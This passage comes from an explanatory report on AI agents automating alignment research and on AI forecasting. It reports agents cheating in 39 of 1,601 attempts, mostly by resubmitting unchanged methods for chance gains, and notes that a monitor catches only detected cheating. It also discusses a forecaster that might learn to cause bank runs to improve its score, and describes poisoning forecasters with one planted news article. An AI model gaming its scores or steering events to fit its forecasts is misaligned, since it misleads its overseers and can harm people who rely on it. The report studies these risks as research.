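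For each problem, four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper, and submitted its code to an AI monitor that checked it against rules, such as a ban on training on the benchmarks or copying answers from a stronger model. The training ran for about 30 minutes on one processor, and then the agent received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results.

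The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the improvements on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the numbers is zero, so agents couldn't win by specializing. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, while one that achieved 30% on all three would score 30%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

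The agents reduced all ten problems. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the improved models did better in almost every case. The agents therefore probably changed how the models behaved, not just their scores on familiar tests.

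#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each and together submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. Chen's team implemented each idea and trained the model three times with it.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the processors. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

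Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents improved theirs through repeated attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general ability. A researcher who saw that their idea had failed the check might have fixed it within an hour.

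The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck made it look better. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. To compare the agents' research ability with people's, someone would have to give people 150 attempts too, or score only the ideas the agents had before receiving any feedback.

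The agents may not need people to suggest methods. In 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the problems, benchmarks and rules, and the agents relied on published research. For flattery, 98% of their methods used a variation of one known approach, and their score was 20.7% without the literature survey, compared with 29.4% with it. That comparison used only one run of each kind.

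Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the count includes only the cheating that the monitoring system caught, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

#### A test on a leading model

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a test of all ten problems. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. Of the study's experiments, this one came closest to Leike's proposal of using one model to align a better one.

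But Sonnet had been optimizing its score on that same kind of test, so the 65% may overstate how much safer the model became. The result also doesn't measure dangers outside the ten problems. Companies most need help with problems that nobody has noticed yet, which have no benchmarks.

### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no benchmark could score. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was trained to handle. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work.

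Many earlier tests of AI-written papers relied on ordinary peer review, which is a noisy measure. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI papers and announce only the accepted ones.

The main test used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as Chen and colleagues' agents. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and additional money for experiments. They handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost every technical fault without help. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

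The problems began when the first ideas failed. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other tested several possible signals of changed data on small or artificial datasets, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

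AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can reliably recognize bad research, developers could use them to reduce the human work of checking, and perhaps to train better researchers. This experiment can't show that they do this reliably, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

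Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers because careful grading required an expert on each question. Chen and colleagues' agents received around 150 automatic scores for each problem, so they could make progress without much judgment about which idea was best. The two studies used different scaffolds, but their results fit Carlsmith's distinction between research with clear measurements and research without them.

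Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The team also disclosed that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. They include Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting. To guard against bias, the team published the reviews and asked twelve colleagues for forecasts in advance. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept. Most of the colleagues also wrongly expected technical errors to defeat the agents.

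Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for developing the best one. A better model might do better, and the team planned further tests with newer models.

### What the AI companies measure

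OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own measures of how much research AI does for them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor.

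That number measures how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a problem. More usefully, OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which research to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did this kind of work badly.

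Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where it works without people. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but it didn't reach level 5 in any area.

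Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). It acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Outsiders may eventually be able to check the figures, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

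Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If these tasks once took 26% of the staff's time and now take none, Amdahl's law implies that research would be at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast as before. Claude also helps with the remaining tasks, so the true figure could be higher, but neither company has published one.

### Would automation speed up capabilities more than safety?

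Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an AI system able to do alignment research would be similar to one that speeds up AI progress in general. He expected companies to automate AI research anyway, in which case building an alignment researcher wouldn't change the overall speed much.

Carlsmith adds that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that safety projects can't add much. He also points out that safety projects can make good use of AI once it is capable enough, which needn't speed anything up. But he thinks it will often be worth speeding up the uses that matter most for safety, especially those that overlap little with capabilities research. His point about spending is reasonable for a small nonprofit but weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose own research is a large part of that spending.

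Capabilities research also has two advantages that don't come from money. More of its results can be measured clearly, which makes them easier to check. Its mistakes also usually do less harm. A company can repeat a failed training run, but a mistake in the safety assessment of a dangerous model might cause a disaster before anyone could correct it. Kirgis and colleagues' result suggests that AI's lack of good judgment would slow some capabilities research too, but they weren't sure how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

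The companies also devote more computing power to capabilities than to safety. According to Raj, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. For the AI-driven part of that work, the share was about 12%. So safety teams seem to use AI more than other teams relative to their size, but they still account for a small part of the total. Anthropic pointed out that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

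Companies could change that share quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for safety reasons, and the computing power those models used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, fell by 59.2% in a week. Training and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A company could move computing power to alignment agents just as fast, at least for problems where the agents can do useful work. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace with capabilities. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

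Chen and colleagues are also concerned that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train. But some dangerous behavior may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and a single test for it could take a week. They suggest training an AI forecaster to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can run the most promising ones first. Researchers could check its predictions within days or weeks, unlike predictions of when AGI will arrive.

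## What happens when people act on AI forecasts and reviews?

An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision, because someone has to read it, decide how much to trust it and act. In experiments, people usually do better with AI help than without it, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Researchers know much less about what happens when a forecast reaches thousands of people or changes the event it describes.

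### Do people and AI forecast better together?

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as the value of the dollar in rubles. Some could talk to GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had told to reason like a superforecaster. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. People with GPT-4-Turbo made errors 24% smaller on average than the control group's.

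Another group had a version of GPT-4-Turbo instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Their errors were 28% smaller than the control group's, so bad advice seemed to help about as much as good advice. Much of this similarity comes from one question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. When the researchers asked the bad assistant directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was almost six times too high. The people using it still did no worse on that question than the control group, so they probably didn't just copy its number.

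Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether people could improve on the AI itself. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and had language models predict which project in each pair would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons between them, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. Everyone read the same anonymous 500-word summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean a useless one:

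| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |

Adding the best investor's judgment made the best model's ranking worse. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who can overrule a better forecaster mostly adds noise.

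The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is small for a sample of 30 projects, though, and choosing the best model in hindsight exaggerates it. Gemini did best of about 20 models on these projects, so it was probably lucky as well as good, and combining it with most other forecasts would have lowered its score. The managers also showed some skill. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised 50% as much.

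The two studies are compatible. Schoenegger and colleagues compared people who had a good assistant with people who had a poor one, but not with the assistant alone. Their participants could also question the assistant and add what they knew. Csaszar and colleagues merged the finished rankings of investors and a model. The investors had read the same summaries as the model, so they had little to add.

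*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of many experiments, found that people working with AI outperformed the better partner alone when that partner was the person, but did worse than the better partner when it was the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reviewed 420 papers on generative AI. It found that people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better partner. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

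For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Anyone who cites it is relying on an AI review. The 2024 review agreed with it despite covering almost entirely different studies, which makes a serious error in the 2026 review less likely.

Simple averaging explains some of the loss. Suppose an AI forecaster's errors have a variance of 1 and a person's have a variance of 4. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of

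(1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25

which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI 80% of the weight and the person 20% reduces the variance to 0.8, which is better than either. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person is zero.

A weaker forecaster is worth including in a combined forecast if their mistakes are different enough from the others'. Xu and colleagues make the same point about combining models. This may be why Alur and colleagues could improve on market prices by combining them with their AI system's forecasts, even though those forecasts were less accurate than the prices. People can help most when they know something the AI couldn't have read, such as a supplier's remark about a rival's schedule. They could give the AI that information and ask it to forecast again.

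### When people trust wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people may follow bad advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A safety team might act on a forecast that the AI based on an article it misread, or never investigate a danger because the AI's literature review left it out.

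Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another experiment in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

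The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested pathology experts. They judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the others tested online workers who had little reason to check the AI's advice.

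People may also check less as AI gets better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Checking a forecast that cites 212 sources, like the one about the common cold, would take a lot of effort. None of these experiments involved forecasting, so the size of the problem in forecasting is unknown.

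### When many people share one mistake

Suppose ten safety teams each have to decide whether to delay a release, and each has a 20% chance of getting a badly wrong forecast. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all use the same AI forecaster and get the same forecast, the chance is 20%.

Combining forecasts from different companies' models may not reduce error much. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions that had already resolved, without letting them search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the earlier formula for averaging forecasts, combining three such models would leave about 85% of a single model's error variance.

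However, the models share fewer misconceptions than the correlation of 0.77 suggests. Spiro measured errors against the outcomes, and a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. If two forecasters always said 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if neither misunderstood anything.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' mistakes had spread to Metaculus users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro found none beyond what ordinary learning would explain, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one measured.

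*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports from earlier research that AI advice can make each person more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Suppose 100 people's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, so the error variance of their average forecast is about 0.21. If they all consult the same AI, their individual variance might fall to 0.7 while the correlation rises to 0.6. The variance of the average would then be 0.42, about twice as large, even though each person had improved. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent evidence of it.

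### A forecast that causes a bank run

A forecast can also cause the event it predicts, such as a bank run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $10 billion. It has $2 billion in cash and $9 billion in loans, which it could sell in a hurry for only 80% of their value. If depositors withdraw up to $6 billion, the bank can still pay everyone. If they withdraw more, it loses so much by selling loans that it can't repay the remaining depositors in full. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first.

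The true chance of a run this month is 5%, but a trusted AI forecaster misreads an article and publishes 90%. Depositors expect one another to act on the forecast, and the chance of a run rises to 95%. The forecast was badly wrong when the AI made it, but it can now expect a Brier score of

(0.90 − 0.95)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05

A correct forecast of 5% that left the depositors calm would have an expected score of 0.0475, almost the same as the other forecast's. Nobody could tell from these scores that one of the forecasts had helped destroy a bank.

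The Brier score could even reward a forecaster for causing runs. If publishing a 99% forecast made a run 99% likely, the expected score would be 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for an honest 5% forecast (lower is better). A system trained on the results of its own published forecasts might learn to cause runs. The training methods described earlier avoid this problem because they use past events, which the model's forecasts can't influence.

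A published forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the 90% forecast had been correct and the central bank responded by guaranteeing all deposits, which lowered the chance of a run to 2%. The forecast would have a very poor expected score of 0.79, even though it might have saved the bank. The forecaster could reduce both problems by showing the central bank the forecast before publishing it, and by giving separate probabilities for a run with and without a guarantee.

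AI forecasts may already be affecting financial markets. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the forecasts were probably having a small impact because some customers use them when trading. If so, AI forecasters that start from market prices may partly be basing their forecasts on one another's.

### Planted news

Someone could also manipulate a forecast by planting false information. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed five leading models a single made-up news article. When a model's original forecast disagreed with the article, the model switched to the article's side 74% to 82% of the time. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, from their published descriptions. Each run can include many searches, and in about 90% of runs at least one search found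 the planted article. They didn't test the companies' own versions, which may be better protected.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar effect in small, openly available models. One fake article moved 56% of the targeted forecasts across 50%.

A team that monitored only its average score might not notice such an attack. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, average accuracy barely changed because the fake articles pointed towards the real outcome on some questions and away from it on others.

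The company deciding whether to delay its hacking model would be an obvious target. It delays only if the chance that a rival releases an equally capable model without a safeguard is below 25%. A false report that a rival was about to release one could push the forecast above 25%, and the company would then release its own model without the safeguard. Lu and Zhang recommend checking that several independent sources support a forecast, allowing for more uncertainty when sources disagree, and comparing the result with a market or a crowd.

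### Who buys AI forecasts?

One of Preseen's cofounders told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can move fast when they think a forecast will make them money. Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and has worked for the British government. These accounts come from companies that sell forecasts, and none of them shows that customers made better decisions.

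AI forecasts attract interest partly because they cost a few dollars, while forecasts from human superforecasters cost more than $10,000. Human forecasts also take more work to arrange. According to Astral Codex Ten, a client has to find the superforecasters, explain exactly what the question means, and then persuade colleagues to take the answer seriously. Only a few institutions do this, such as Google DeepMind, which used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models.

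The best forecasts may become expensive. The Hindustan Times expects startups to charge hedge funds and governments more than FutureSearch charges the public. Preseen's cofounder predicted that AI systems would soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket, and that ordinary investors without expensive tools would be unable to profit there. He was also a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

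For AGI safety, it matters who sees the forecasts as well as who can afford them. A hedge fund loses its advantage if it shares a forecast, but a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if rival companies and regulators see it. A market led by hedge funds may therefore produce few public forecasts.

### Will people listen?

Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to expect that people will trust AI forecasts more than human ones. Many people think it is absurd for a person to say that a candidate has an 11% chance of winning, but they expect such precision from a computer. An AI system can also become a well-known brand that everyone can use and cite, whereas a famous forecaster like Nate Silver has limited time. It may seem less politically biased than a person, and unlike traders on a prediction market, it isn't trying to win the reader's money.

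Governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports, so adding an AI's expert opinion may change nothing. People also repeat false claims online that they could check in a moment with an AI system. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten is pessimistic about changing this quickly, and admits he dismissed two AI forecasts about a treaty to slow AI. But if AI forecasters make some very good predictions over the next several years, people might gradually learn to rely on them.

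Decision-makers may also ignore forecasts for a good reason. Telling the Future points out that they can't work out what to do from a single probability. They need to know why the event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An AI forecaster can answer dozens of follow-up questions cheaply, which might make its forecasts easier to use than a human team's.

People can trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people followed AI when it was wrong and discounted it when it was right. A strong brand would make people trust AI more in both cases, without helping them tell when it is right.

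### What should a safety team record?

A safety team can find out whether it relies on AI too much or too little, but only if it keeps records before it knows the outcomes. For each forecast, it should write down:

- The exact question, how it will resolve, and which decision depends on it.
- The team's own forecast, made before anyone sees the AI's.
- The AI's forecast, the version of the system, the date, and saved copies of the main sources.
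- The final forecast and the reason for any change.
- What the team decided, and whether anyone published the forecast or tried to change the outcome.

A team that makes its own forecast before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this also reduces over-reliance, although the pathology experts decided first and still sometimes gave up correct answers.

Suppose that after 100 questions resolve, the team's own forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.20, the AI's have 0.15 and the final ones have 0.18. The AI helped the team, but the team would have done better to use the AI's forecasts unchanged. By the earlier rule of thumb, the standard error for 100 questions is 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 is only weak evidence. The team should also count how often the AI's forecast moved it towards the right answer and how often away.

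If a forecast of a 60% chance of a security breach leads the team to fix a weakness, and no breach follows, an ordinary score would count the forecast as a mistake. The team should leave forecasts it acted on out of the average and record what it expected to happen if it hadn't acted.

For a literature review, the team should save the search terms, the date, and the lists of papers the system kept and rejected. It should also mark which claims someone checked against the original paper. If an important study turns up later, the team can then see whether the search missed it or the system found it and rejected it.
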